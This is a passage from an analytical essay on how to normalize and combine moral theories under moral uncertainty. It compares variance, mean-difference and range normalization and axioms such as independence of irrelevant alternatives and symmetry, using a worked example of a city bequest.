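Suppose that the theories one already takes seriously give each option a combined score S, and that B is slightly ahead of A. Now add a small credence p in a theory T, on which A is better than B by a gap d. The new combined score is

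pT + (1 − p)S

and A overtakes B if B's lead was less than pd/(1 − p), which is close to pd when p is small.

B's lead isn't known in advance, but if its probability distribution is smooth, the chance that it falls between 0 and pd is roughly proportional to pd. Doubling the gap d therefore doubles the chance that the extra credence decides the choice between the two options. Adding up these chances over all pairs of options gives a total proportional to the average gap between two options, which is MD. For every theory to have the same chance of being decisive, all theories need the same MD.

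For a utilitarian, being decisive matters far more when it prevents a million deaths than when it prevents a pinprick. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think that a theory's influence should reflect such differences, so they multiply the chance of changing the decision by the gain in value according to the theory. The chance and the gain are each proportional to the gap d, so their product is proportional to d², and a gap ten times as large counts a hundred times as much. The average of d² over all pairs of entries is exactly twice the variance, so equal expected gains require equal variances.

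A theory has no natural unit for measuring its gain, so the argument uses the same normalized scale that is used to choose between the options. Variance normalization therefore equalizes the theories' expected gains as measured on its own scale, and there is no independent scale on which to check that they are equal.

The proof also needs several assumptions about what the decision-maker doesn't know. The combined scores must have a smooth distribution, or the chance of overtaking would not be proportional to the gap. Relabelling the options must leave this distribution unchanged, so that no pair is more likely than another to be a close contest. Almost every pattern of scores must be possible. And whether an option appears on a menu must not depend on what else is on it, which is rarely true in practice. A city that can afford a large shelter can usually afford a small one too. (A more technical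 condition keeps the averages finite.)

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which studies how agents with different values could reach a compromise, describes these ignorance assumptions as relatively strong. It also objects that under variance normalization one party can expect to lose from the compromise. That would give a person good reason to refuse it, but the objection matters less here because moral theories don't accept or refuse compromises.

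The theorem's crucial assumption for rigging is a probability distribution over the menus the decision-maker might face. Each option counts in proportion to its probability of appearing on a menu. X therefore counts if it has any chance of appearing, but otherwise its weight is zero and the city builds the shelter. The theorem holds in both cases, because it applies to any distribution that meets the conditions. The argument thus shows how to treat theories equally once somebody has specified how likely each menu is, but it can't show whether X belongs on any of them.

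Even a very small probability of X appearing is enough to reverse the decision. Suppose that A and B each appear on half of all menus. The concert hall is then chosen if X appears on more than about 0.35% of menus under variance normalization, or more than about 1.4% under MD normalization.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues define an option as something the decision-maker has the power to make true, which seems to exclude X. But they take the probabilities from the decision-maker's fundamental prior. Someone who starts out with no idea whether there are animals on Mars, or what a city could do to them, might well assign a probability of 0.35% to a menu containing X.

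*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) applies variance normalization to artificial agents that make a series of decisions. It also points out that earlier work on the method doesn't specify which distribution of values the variance should be calculated from. The paper uses the variance of a theory's values at each time step, averaged over the time steps, but the voting-power argument would work equally well with other distributions.

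### How each measure responds to added outcomes

In the bequest example, the concert hall wins whenever the ratio of theory 2's spread to theory 1's is more than 1.5. The table gives this ratio for each of the six measures, weighting every entry equally. X and the four mild outcomes are the same as before. The last column instead adds an impossible twin of the concert hall, on land the city could never obtain. Like the real hall, the twin is worth 1 on theory 1 and 0 on theory 2.

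| Measure | A and B only | With X | With four mild outcomes | With a twin of the hall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Max-mean | 1 | 7.3 | 1 | 2 |
| Mean-min | 1 | 12.7 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 11.0 | 1.7 | 1 |
| MD | 1 | 10 | 1.8 | 1 |
| MADAM | 1 | 10 | 3 | 1 |

X reverses the decision under every measure. The mild outcomes reverse it under standard deviation, MD and MADAM, and the twin reverses it under max-mean. The twin doesn't reverse it under mean-min, but an impossible twin of the shelter would raise the mean-min ratio to 2, so a supporter who added one to help the shelter would make it lose. Range is the only measure that the adviser can't change with outcomes whose values lie between those of A and B.

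X has a third of the weight here because the list is short. Suppose instead that an impossible outcome has 1% of the weight and is worth much more or much less than everything else on the list. If L is its distance from the other values, the spread approaches the following multiples of L as L grows.

| Measure | Extremely bad outcome | Extremely good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 |
| Max-mean | 0.01 | 0.99 |
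| Mean-min | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Standard deviation | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| MD | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| MADAM | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Max-mean protects well against imaginary catastrophes, as Armstrong hoped, but hardly at all against imaginary paradises. MADAM and MD are much less sensitive than range to an outlier of either kind, and standard deviation is in between. But all the multiples are above zero, so an adviser who can freely choose L can make any of these measures as large as necessary. Statisticians call this a lack of robustness. According to *On the efficiency of Gini's mean difference* (2014), standard deviation, mean deviation and mean difference all have a breakdown point of zero in large samples, meaning an arbitrarily small share of bad data can make the result arbitrarily wrong.

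Theories without a best or worst outcome are another problem for range. On total utilitarianism, for example, adding another happy person always improves a world, so there is no range to divide by. Variance can handle many such theories if someone chooses weights that fall quickly enough as the values become more extreme, and MacAskill and colleagues count this in its favour. If outcomes worth 1, 2, 3 and so on have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the variance is 2 even though the values have no upper limit.

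The measures that are least sensitive to an outlier are the most sensitive to crowding. With ninety-eight mild outcomes on the list instead of four, theory 1's normalized gap between A and B rises from 2 to about 14 under variance normalization, about 50 under MD and 100 under MADAM, but stays at 1 under range normalization. Suppose a small share m of the entries lie at a distance L from the rest. They contribute about mL to MADAM, √m × L to the standard deviation and L to the range. These entries therefore barely affect MADAM, which is desirable if they are impossible extremes. But if they are the real options, and the adviser has surrounded them with filler, the measured spread is far too small, which gives the theory far too much weight. Other distances in the geometric argument's family give different compromises, but none avoids both problems.

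Measures designed to resist outliers handle crowding even worse. The interquartile range is the gap between the values a quarter and three quarters of the way up the list, so a single outlier on a long list barely affects it. But with the four mild outcomes added, theory 1's values are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and its interquartile range is zero. It would be wrong to leave the theory out as if it were indifferent, because it clearly ranks the concert hall above the shelter. If the middle values differed very slightly, the interquartile range would be tiny and theory 1 would determine almost every choice.

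A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* wanted a method that works from a random sample of policies rather than a complete list, and thought some form of variance would probably suit this best. A random sample will usually miss the best and worst policies, which determine the range. Sampling gives some protection against a single extreme outcome. If X is one entry in ten thousand, a sample of a hundred has only about a 1% chance of including it. Sampling doesn't protect against crowding, because filler makes up about the same share of the sample as of the full list.

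Range normalization is the easiest to audit. For each theory, a critic only has to check whether the best and worst outcomes on the list could really happen. If both could, no impossible outcome elsewhere on the list affects the scale. Under variance normalization, the critic has to check every outcome and its weight.

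## Testing a rule for independence and symmetry

Every measure of spread has a weakness that an adviser could exploit. An alternative to testing more measures on examples is to list the properties a good rule should have and ask whether any rule could have them all. Economists call such properties axioms and have studied the relevant ones since the mid-twentieth century.

### Two kinds of independence

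The mayor's choice between a concert hall and an animal shelter should not depend on imaginary herds on Mars. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is the axiom that the ranking of the options on the menu does not depend on how the theories value anything off the menu. If a rule satisfies IIA, nobody can rig it by changing the value of an option off the menu. For example, X is off the menu, so the ranking is the same whether theory 2 values X at −9 or −9,000.

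A related axiom is menu independence, which means that removing an option from the menu does not change the ranking of those that remain. If the city could also have built a swimming pool and then finds that it can't afford one, the hall and the shelter should keep their order. IIA concerns the values of things nobody can choose, while menu independence concerns what people can choose. (The axiom that John Nash used for bargaining is also known as IIA, but it is closer to menu independence.)

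IIA became famous through Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains. Arrow looked for a procedure that turns individual rankings into one social ranking. It had to work for every combination of rankings, respect unanimous preferences and give no one the power of a dictator. It also had to satisfy IIA by comparing any two alternatives using only people's rankings of those two. Arrow proved that no procedure can do all of this with three or more alternatives. He considered only procedures that use rankings because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Range normalization does add utilities, on a scale that it takes from the list of alternatives. Arrow complained that a dominated alternative can change the result, which happens because the scale depends on alternatives that should be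 irrelevant.

Arrow's condition on pairs combines both kinds of independence. Peitler and Schlag point out that Arrow assumed menu independence without stating it as an axiom, because he supposed that society uses the same ranking to choose from every menu. They know of only one earlier paper that noticed this, by Amartya Sen in 1993. The distinction matters because a rule can satisfy either axiom without the other.

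### What irrelevant alternatives can reveal

Many economists think that IIA is too strong. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, imagines having to choose between x and y for five kindergarten children. Four of them prefer x and one prefers y, so x looks better. Pearce then learns that the four would get 1,001 toys under x and 1,000 under y, while the fifth has a fatal illness and will get treatment only under y. The children's rankings haven't changed, but Pearce would now hurry to choose y, because Pearce cares about the alternatives themselves and a child's ranking is "just a shadow cast by what the alternatives are like".

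This example has only two alternatives, both available, so it doesn't conflict with IIA. Peitler and Schlag create a conflict by adding four alternatives that nobody can bring about. In z₁ the first child dies and all the others get 1,001 toys, in z₂ the second child dies, and so on up to z₄. Suppose, for illustration, that every child values death at 0, living with 1,000 toys at 0.999 and living with 1,001 toys at 1. If only x and y are considered, range normalization stretches each child's preference to the full scale, and x wins by 4 to 1. If z₁ to z₄ are included, y wins by 4.995 to 4.

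So unreachable outcomes reverse this decision, just as X reverses the mayor's. But here the reversal is clearly an improvement, because the four added outcomes show how little one toy matters compared with a life.

But they work only because Peitler and Schlag picked them well. Each child's scale now runs from the same calamity to the same happy life. Suppose someone adds z₅, in which the first four children get their 1,001 toys and the fifth suffers a fate a thousand times as bad as death. The fifth child's range grows from 1 to 1,001, so the gap between dying and living shrinks to about 0.001 on the normalized scale. That is no more than each of the other children loses by giving up one toy, so x wins again by about four to one. We can tell that z₅ doesn't belong on the list because we already know that death is about equally bad for every child. We usually have no such knowledge about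 moral theories, and if we did, we could use it to set the scale directly.

Dhillon and Mertens (1999), however, argue in *Relative Utilitarianism* that IIA must be abandoned if information about strength of preference has to come from people's preferences. Because a theory's unit is arbitrary, its preference for A over B does not show how large the gap between them is. Only a third alternative can show this, for example by how the theory ranks it against a coin toss between A and B.

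Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, gives an example of what Arrow's condition on pairs rules out. One agent values options f, g and h at 1, 0 and α, and the other values them at 0, 1 and α, so h is a compromise. Option h is nearly worthless to both agents if α is 0.01, and nearly as good as their favourites if α is 0.99. But each agent's ranking is the same for every α between 0 and 1, so Arrow's condition requires the social ranking to stay the same too.

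IIA is useful in elections because it prevents a spoiler candidate from changing who wins between two others. Maskin, in *A Resolution of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, argues that the condition is stronger than this purpose requires and makes voting rules ignore how intensely voters feel. According to Peitler and Schlag, Maskin's weaker version lets the comparison of two alternatives depend on how many others are ranked between them. Sen was cautious about treating that number as evidence of intensity. In a passage that Pearce quotes, he notes that many alternatives can fit into a small gap, and that a large gap may be empty by chance.

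An adviser could also easily exploit it. The Borda count is a voting rule that gives an option one point for each option it beats and half a point for each tie. With only the hall and the shelter listed, the shelter wins 0.6 to 0.4 after weighting by credence. Adding the four mild Martian outcomes puts the hall five points ahead on theory 1 and the shelter only three points ahead on theory 2, so the hall wins 2.0 to 1.8 after the same weighting.

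### Why symmetry conflicts with independence

Even if one accepts the loss of information to protect against rigging, IIA conflicts with another attractive axiom, symmetry. Symmetry holds that relabelling the options makes no difference to how theories are combined. Armstrong wanted a rule for combining utility functions to satisfy IIA, but settled for weaker axioms because of this conflict.

The proof needs two theories, u and v, with equal credence. Suppose first that there are only two options, A and B. A is worth 1 on u and 0 on v, and B is worth 0 on u and 1 on v. Swapping the names of the options turns u into v and v into u. Since the theories have equal credence, this is the same problem, so a symmetric rule must rank A and B equally.

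We now add an option C, worth 3 on u and −0.5 on v. The unit and zero of v are arbitrary, so 2v + 1 represents the same theory.

| Option | u | v | 2v + 1 | u + 2v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 3 | −0.5 | 0 | 2 |

With v rescaled to 2v + 1, the theories are symmetric again. B is worth 0 on u and 3 on 2v + 1, C is worth 3 and 0, and A is worth 1 on both. Symmetry therefore requires a tie between B and C. If the rule gives weight w₁ to u and w₂ to 2v + 1, B scores 3w₂ and C scores 3w₁, so the two weights must be equal. The rule must then maximize u + 2v, which ranks B above A by 2 to 1, although A and B were tied before C was added.

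If C is on the menu, the rule violates menu independence. If C is off the menu but the rule still treats all labels as interchangeable, it violates IIA. The second violation occurs even when the list's length stays fixed. If C is worth 0.5 on both theories, A and B tie, but if its values change to 3 and −0.5, B wins.

The proof works for any measure of spread, as long as every entry counts equally. Under that condition, all six measures in the last comparison give v twice the weight of u, and so would any new one, because 2v + 1 and u take the same three values, 0, 1 and 3.

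The symmetry argument seems to depend on equal credences, because symmetry alone doesn't determine what to do when the credences are 49% and 51%. Stuart Armstrong's *A permutation argument for comparing utility functions* (2017) extends the idea to unequal credences. Suppose that two theories, u and v, take the same values once rescaled but attach them to different options. One can then treat them as a single theory, together with uncertainty about which option is which. This is like knowing that one of three boxes contains a prize worth 3 but not knowing which. People handle that kind of uncertainty by weighting each possibility by its probability, so the rule should maximize pu + (1 − p)v, where p is the credence in u.

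This argument applies to the mayor's choice. With only the hall and the shelter, both theories take the values 0 and 1, and the shelter wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Adding an impossible outcome D, worth −0.5 on theory 1 and 3 on theory 2, changes the result. Doubling theory 1's values and adding 1 gives 3 for the hall, 1 for the shelter and 0 for D, while theory 2 gives them 0, 1 and 3. The hall then scores 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 0 = 1.2 and the shelter 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.0, so the city builds the hall.

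A commenter suspected that Armstrong's conclusion went beyond what the assumptions supported, and thought the answer might depend on how one matched the options of one theory with those of the other. Armstrong replied that every matching gives the same recommendation. That seems correct, but the argument also assumes that the theories disagree only about which option is which. This assumption is false if a value of 3 on theory 2 really represents more than a value of 3 on theory 1. Armstrong considers the argument suggestive rather than a proof that theories should be normalized one at a time.

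Armstrong's argument also shuffles strategies that the agent can actually carry out, and D is not one of them.

### Relabelling only what is equally achievable

The commenter who objected to impossible outcomes found IIA more compelling than symmetry, partly because a relabelling can swap something the city can do with something it can't. One could therefore require symmetry only for relabellings that swap equally achievable outcomes.

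This blocks the proof when C is impossible, because B and C are no longer interchangeable. Some rules satisfy both IIA and the restricted form of symmetry. One is range normalization over the menu, which takes the best and worst values only from available options. Peitler and Schlag use a restricted axiom of this kind, called neutrality. Under it, swapping the labels of two alternatives also swaps whether each is on the menu.

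A rule that satisfies IIA and even this weaker symmetry must still violate menu independence. If C in the table is impossible, its values don't matter under IIA, so A and B tie. If the city then acquires the means to bring C about, all three options are achievable, B and C are interchangeable again, and B beats A. Adding C to the menu has therefore changed the ranking of A and B.

Achievability also comes in degrees, which creates another problem for the restricted axiom. Suppose the city has a 99% chance of completing the hall and a 98% chance of completing the shelter. No swap preserves achievability exactly, so the axiom no longer applies and doesn't rule out even very unequal treatment of the two. A better version lists policies and gives each its expected utility. The risk of failure is then part of a policy's value and availability no longer comes in degrees, so restricted symmetry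 becomes ordinary symmetry among available policies.

The commenter also objected that a policy often has parts, such as what to do if it rains and what to do if it doesn't, and that theories assign each part its own value. Relabellings that scramble the parts may not be true symmetries either. This is a good reason not to apply the axiom to every list of policies, but it doesn't affect the proof, because one counterexample is enough and A, B and C can be three simple acts without parts.

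### Weaker forms of independence

Since a symmetric rule cannot satisfy full independence, several economists and philosophers have looked for weaker versions that it can satisfy. Armstrong, working with Toby Ord, Owen Cotton-Barratt and William MacAskill, proposed three. Cloning indifference requires the rule to treat several strategies as one if they are equivalent on every theory. The other two concern observations that don't matter. For example, an agent who will see either white or blue paper can form new plans, such as "build the hall if the paper is white", but these plans add nothing that matters on any theory. Weak irrelevance requires that ruling out one of the two colours changes nothing. Strong irrelevance requires the same even if the agent might observe something else entirely.

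To see how a rule can fail the strong version, suppose the mayor is about to open a letter. With probability two-thirds, it offers a choice between the hall and the shelter, and the paper is then equally likely to be white or blue. Otherwise, it offers a choice between two methods of controlling rats, which are equally good on theory 1 but worth 2 and 0 on theory 2. If the mayor ignores the colour of the paper, there are four policies, and theory 2's standard deviation is about 1.41 times theory 1's. This ratio is below the threshold of 1.5, so under variance normalization the city would build the shelter. If the mayor distinguishes white paper from blue, there are eight policies, the ratio is about 1.73, and the city would build the hall.

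This happens because an agent who can respond separately to white and blue paper has many plans that do one thing if the paper is white and another if it is blue. These plans have middling values, so they reduce the variance from halls and shelters but not the variance from rats. Under range normalization, the ratio is 2 with or without the colours, and the hall wins either way.

Armstrong compared five methods using these three axioms and a fourth, utility reflection, which requires a theory and its exact opposite to get the same scale.

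| Method | Utility reflection | Cloning indifference | Weak irrelevance | Strong irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Max-mean | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Mean-min | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| MD | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Variance | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |

Range normalization is the only method that satisfies all four axioms, "despite its crudeness", as Armstrong put it. But the axioms are not equally important. Failing cloning indifference matters less if a measure can divide an option's weight among its copies, and Armstrong favoured max-mean even though it fails two of the axioms. He also considered dropping dominated options before setting the scale, which would remove the original X but not a version of X that is extremely good on theory 2.

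Dhillon and Mertens weaken IIA differently, mainly by removing the requirement that social preferences ignore changes in the intensity of people's preferences. Their weaker axiom still prevents redundant alternatives from affecting how the others are ranked. An alternative is redundant if some lottery over the others is exactly as good on every theory. For example, a project with half a hall and half a shelter, worth 0.5 on both theories, is redundant because a coin toss between the hall and the shelter is also worth 0.5 on both. With this axiom and weakened versions of Arrow's others, the only possible rule is to normalize each theory's values by their range and add them.

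Brandl extends the result to agents who disagree about probabilities as well as values. The resulting rule averages their probabilities and adds their range-normalized utilities. Besides independence of redundant acts, it rests on five axioms:

- If society is indifferent between two acts, and a member who was indifferent between all acts comes to prefer one of the two, society should prefer it too (provided that the member's new probabilities and society's old ones agree about what each act is likely to produce).
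- If everyone is indifferent between all acts, so is society.
- Nobody can impose their own probabilities on society.
- Small changes in individual preferences cause only small changes in society's.
- Relabelling the members makes no difference.

The proviso in the first axiom deals with agreement for incompatible reasons. In one of Brandl's examples, an act f produces outcome a in one state of the world and outcome b in the other. One agent is 90% sure of the first state and cares about a, while another is 90% sure of the second and cares about b. Both give f an expected value of 0.9, but only because they disagree about the facts and about what is valuable. It would be odd for society to count this as two independent reasons for f.

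Every outcome in Brandl's framework is reachable. An act is any assignment of outcomes to states of the world (subject to a technical condition), so some act produces X whatever happens, and X is as available as the concert hall. Each agent's range covers every outcome in the model. The theorem therefore supports range normalization once the model contains the right outcomes.

### Peitler and Schlag's two theorems

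Peitler and Schlag keep the menu separate from the set of all possible alternatives, which makes their results more useful here. They start with five axioms and show that no rule satisfies all of them. Each of their two theorems then weakens one axiom and keeps the other four.

| Axiom | Requirement, stated for moral theories | First theorem | Second theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationality | The combined ranking obeys the standard axioms of choice under risk | Kept | Kept |
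| Strong Pareto | An option at least as good on every theory is at least as good overall, and better overall if it is better on some theory | Kept | Kept |
| Anonymity | Exchanging the values of two theories makes no difference | Kept | Kept |
| IIA | Values of alternatives off the menu make no difference | Kept | Weakened |
| Menu independence | Removing options does not change the ranking of the rest | Weakened | Kept |

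The impossibility applies to rules that start only from each theory's own preferences. If a common unit comes from outside the list, the raw sum of values satisfies both kinds of independence.

Both weakened axioms apply only to comparable alternatives. An alternative is comparable to a set if, according to each theory, some lottery over the set is exactly as good. The lottery can differ between theories, whereas redundancy requires the same one for all of them. In the first theorem, removing options from the menu must not change the ranking of the others if the removed options are comparable to those that remain. The only rule that satisfies all the axioms is then range normalization over the menu. In the second theorem, changing the values of alternatives off the menu must make no difference if those alternatives are comparable to the rest both before and after the change. The only rule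 that satisfies all the axioms is then range normalization over all possible alternatives.

The proof shows why the weights depend on each theory's range. Suppose the menu contained the hall, the shelter and X, and for simplicity that the two theories have equal credence. Theory 1's values run from 0 to 1 and theory 2's from −9 to 1. Now add an option P₁ that is as good as possible on theory 1 and as bad as possible on theory 2, so it is worth 1 and −9. Add another, P₂, that is the reverse, worth 0 and 1. Both are comparable to the original menu, so adding them does not change its ranking. They are also mirror images, and the axioms together require the rule to rank them equally. With weights w₁ and w₂, a tie means that w₁ − 9w₂ = w₂, so w₁ = 10w₂, as in range normalization. The axioms allow options to be added up to the limits of each theory's range but not beyond, and the tie at those limits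 determines the scale.

Both theorems weight every individual equally, so to give the theories credences of 0.4 and 0.6, one can count theory 1 as two individuals and theory 2 as three. The theorems require at least 2n + 4 possible alternatives for n individuals, or fourteen for these five. With ten or fewer, other rules also satisfy the axioms. The mayor's two options are therefore too few by themselves, but the other alternatives don't have to be available to the mayor.

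Requiring a rule only to ignore redundant alternatives would not be enough in place of comparability. Peitler and Schlag describe a rule, adapted from Sprumont, that multiplies each theory's range-normalized values by a further weight. The weights are the factors 1 + u₁ and 1 + u₂ at the lottery that maximizes their product, where u₁ and u₂ are the lottery's normalized values on the two theories. With equal credences and only the hall and the shelter, the best lottery is a coin toss, both weights are 1.5 and the options tie. Adding an outcome worth 1 on theory 1 and 0.9 on theory 2 changes the weights to 2 and 1.9, which breaks the tie in the hall's favour. The rule ignores all redundant alternatives, but an outcome within both theories' ranges can still affect it. Brandl's first axiom excludes rules like this because they let a theory's weight depend on what other theories value.

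The first theorem seems to be what the mayor needs, since range normalization over the menu satisfies IIA and nobody can rig it with X, but with only two options the rule loses the sensitivity to stakes that made expected choiceworthiness attractive. Each theory that isn't indifferent then gives one option 1 and the other 0, so the rule just adds up the credences favoring each option. It picks x over y for the kindergarten children by four to one. When there are only two theories, it follows the more probable one, as My Favorite Theory does.

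A series of such choices can also go in a circle. Suppose the mayor has a credence of one third in each of three theories. The first ranks three projects in the order A, B, C, the second in the order B, C, A, and the third in the order C, A, B. If the mayor considers two projects at a time, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two thirds to one third. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, which helped motivate Arrow's work. A city that paid a small fee for each switch could pay three times and end up with the project it started with.

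Peitler and Schlag use an example of Sen's to defend weakening menu independence. A polite guest may leave the last apple in the bowl but take one if there are two, so the presence of a second apple changes how taking an apple compares with taking nothing. But taking the last apple can be described as a different option from taking one of two, and a theory of good manners can value those options differently. The mayor's circle cannot be explained this way, because the value each theory gives a project stays the same throughout.

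They therefore recommend range normalization over the menu mainly for bargaining, where a fair share depends on what the parties can achieve together. For policymaking, they prefer normalizing over all possible alternatives, because governments often face a series of yes-or-no decisions, and menu independence keeps those decisions consistent.

### Outcomes beyond the existing range

With all possible alternatives on the list, the mayor's choices no longer form a cycle, but X is a problem again. Each weaker axiom protects against only some additions. The table shows which protections apply when somebody adds an outcome to a list containing only the hall and the shelter.

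| Added outcome | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Copy of a listed option? | Redundant? | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A twin of the hall | 1 | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Half a hall and half a shelter | 0.5 | 0.5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| A mild Martian outcome | 0.5 | 0 | No | No | Yes |
| X | 0.5 | −9 | No | No | No |

Comparability covers the most outcomes, but only those that lie between the best and worst existing values on every theory. X is not comparable, because no lottery between the hall and the shelter is worth −9 on theory 2. Range normalization depends only on the extremes, so it passes all these tests, which involve only outcomes that leave the extremes unchanged. Adding X can distort its result because X changes an extreme.

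The trouble can also arise in realistic cases. Peitler and Schlag apply their second rule to a government that must decide whether to let a monopolist charge students and adults different prices. They measure each group's surplus, which is the amount buyers would have been willing to pay beyond the price. With different prices, students get a surplus of $10,000 and adults get $61,250. With a single price, students get $2,500 and adults get $80,000. The usual method adds the dollars and favours the single price. Peitler and Schlag instead divide each group's surplus by the most it could get, which is its surplus when the price equals the cost of production, here zero. That maximum is $40,000 for students and $245,000 for adults. If the groups are the same size, students lose 0.19 from the single price and adults gain 0.08, so under their rule the government should allow different prices.

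The government in this example can only allow or forbid different prices. Neither policy lowers the price to zero, so the scale depends on outcomes that neither can produce. Peitler and Schlag regard the limits as natural, since no firm would sell below cost. But suppose someone adds an outcome in which students also receive a large cash grant. Once it is worth more than $98,000 to them, their loss counts for less than the adults' gain, and the rule favors the single price.

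Peitler and Schlag recommend using only their two rules. This prevents a planner from picking a convenient list somewhere between the menu and the set of all possible alternatives, but the planner can still decide that cash grants are possible alternatives.

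## Choosing which outcomes count

Peitler and Schlag allow a planner to normalize over either the menu or the set of all possible alternatives. Philosophers and economists have proposed several other lists, which differ in how they treat impossible outcomes. The bequest example can test them all. On theory 1, the concert hall (A) is worth 1, the shelter (B) is worth 0, and X is worth 0.5. On theory 2, they are worth 0, 1, and −9. With a credence of 0.4 in theory 1 and 0.6 in theory 2, the hall wins whenever theory 2's spread is more than 1.5 times theory 1's.

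### Only the present menu

The shortest list contains only the available options. Lockhart uses it in the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories, which sets the rightness of the best available action equal across theories, and does the same for the worst. However, if a theory ranks all the available actions equally, they all count as maximally right on that theory. Because the list excludes impossible outcomes, they cannot affect the result. X is not available to the mayor, so both theories have a range of 1 and the city builds the shelter.

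Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, makes four objections to Lockhart's principle. One is that the ranking of two actions depends on which other actions are available. Suppose the city could spend part of the bequest on poisoning every stray dog and the rest on a smaller concert hall, and that this option has the same values as X. Because this option is available, theory 2's range is 10 and the full-sized hall beats the shelter by 0.94 to 0.60. If the council then bans the poisoning of dogs, the shelter wins by 0.6 to 0.4. The ban changes what the city builds, even though nobody was going to poison any dogs. An adviser who can't use impossible outcomes can therefore still try to change the ranking by looking for dreadful possible ones.

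Sepielli also objects that the principle can assign moral values inconsistently. Before the ban, it counts theory 2's gap between the hall and the shelter a tenth as much as theory 1's, but after the ban it counts the two gaps equally. These weightings can't both be correct if the principle describes how much is really at stake on each theory. MacAskill and colleagues find Lockhart's wording ambiguous, and read the principle as advice on what to do when theories can't be compared. On that reading, there is no fact about relative stakes for either weighting to get wrong, so the objection is much weaker.

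The third objection, which does not depend on that reading, is that a series of decisions made by the principle can turn out worse than another available series. For example, suppose the mayor has credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 in three theories and considers three proposals, one at a time. Rejecting a proposal is worth 0 on every theory, and the values of separate decisions add up.

| Proposal | Theory with credence 0.4 | Theory with credence 0.3 | Other theory with credence 0.3 |
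|---|---|---|---|
| New bridge | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| New harbour | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| New airport | 1 | −3 | 1 |
| All three | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Each decision has only two options, so range normalization makes every gap equal to 1, and a loss of 3 counts the same as a gain of 1. The bridge and the airport are each accepted by 0.7 to 0.3, and the harbour by 0.6 to 0.4. But every theory ranks accepting all three below rejecting all three. Using the same scale for all three decisions would prevent this result, because accepting all three scores −1 on every theory, which gives a negative sum whatever the weights.

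In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson finds the same kind of failure in several rules that avoid comparing values between theories, including My Favourite Theory, the Borda count and variance normalization. Each rule sometimes prescribes a series of choices that is worse in expectation than the opposite choices, according to every theory in which the person has any credence.

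Sepielli's last objection is that Lockhart's principle is arbitrary. Lockhart had expected this objection, and admitted that he might seem to have invented the principle just to make moral hedging possible (that is, choosing an option because it is acceptable on several theories). MacAskill and colleagues trace most of the problems with Lockhart's account to the way it rescales theories within each decision. The arbitrariness objection instead concerns the measure of spread, and applies whatever the list contains.

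Sepielli's *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2006) also raises a simpler complaint. The principle treats theories equally in every decision, even when much more is at stake on one theory than on another. For example, whether to tell a lie may matter little on utilitarianism and a great deal on a Kantian theory.

### Why changing the measure doesn't help

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, borrowing terms from Amartya Sen, call a method narrow if it rescales theories within each decision and broad if it uses one scale for all decisions. They prefer broad methods, mainly because narrow ones ignore how stakes differ between decisions. They also prove that every narrow statistical method, whatever its measure of spread, can produce a cycle like the one in the mayor's choice between three projects. Their example has three theories and three options, here called P, Q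 and R.

| Option | Theory with credence 0.4 | Theory with credence 0.3 | Other theory with credence 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| R | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When only two options are available, every measure makes the gap between them the same size for each theory, so the option with more credence behind it wins. Q beats P by 0.7 to 0.3, R beats Q by 0.7 to 0.3, and P beats R by 0.6 to 0.4.

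When all three options are available, each theory has the values 0, 1 and 2, and range normalization gives P a score of 0.45, Q 0.50 and R 0.55. R wins, but if Q, a losing option, becomes unavailable, P beats R.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues count the cycle as a reason to reject narrow methods, though not necessarily a decisive one. A broad method avoids the cycle because it uses the same weights in every decision. Each option then has a single score, and ranking options by a single score can't produce a cycle. Narrow methods are easier to use because they only require knowing how the available options compare on each theory. A broad method requires at least a rough idea of where these options stand among all the options anyone might face.

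### Everything conceivable

A broad method needs a list of options that stays the same from one decision to the next. The most inclusive list contains every conceivable option. Sepielli considers a version of Lockhart's principle that compares theories over all conceivable situations, and concludes that it too has serious flaws.

If every conceivable outcome counts, X goes on the list, but so does Y, in which people suffer as badly on theory 1 as the Martian herds do on theory 2, and the two cancel out. Nobody could manipulate a complete list by adding outcomes, but nobody can write a complete list either. The result therefore depends on where people stop, and on whether they imagine human suffering as thoroughly as animal suffering.

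Even with a complete list, some theories would have no range, and others would have a range as large as the one that made Sophie's lie impermissible under range normalization.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject this list for another reason. On many moral views, how good an option is depends on what else one could do. Pulling one of two drowning children out of a river seems admirable if the other is out of reach, but much less so if one could have saved both at no extra risk. So the rescue has no single value to enter on a list of all conceivable options.

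Some economists make the list manageable by requiring only that it include extreme enough outcomes. According to Gonczarowski and Segev, Kaneko and Nakamura (1979) used an outcome that is worst for everyone, such as the death of all members of society. Dhillon and Mertens wanted a set broad enough to contain each person's best and worst alternative. It is easier to find an outcome that is worst for every person than one that is worst on every moral theory. The end of humanity may be the worst outcome on theory 1, but on theory 2 it might be an improvement if people treat animals badly enough.

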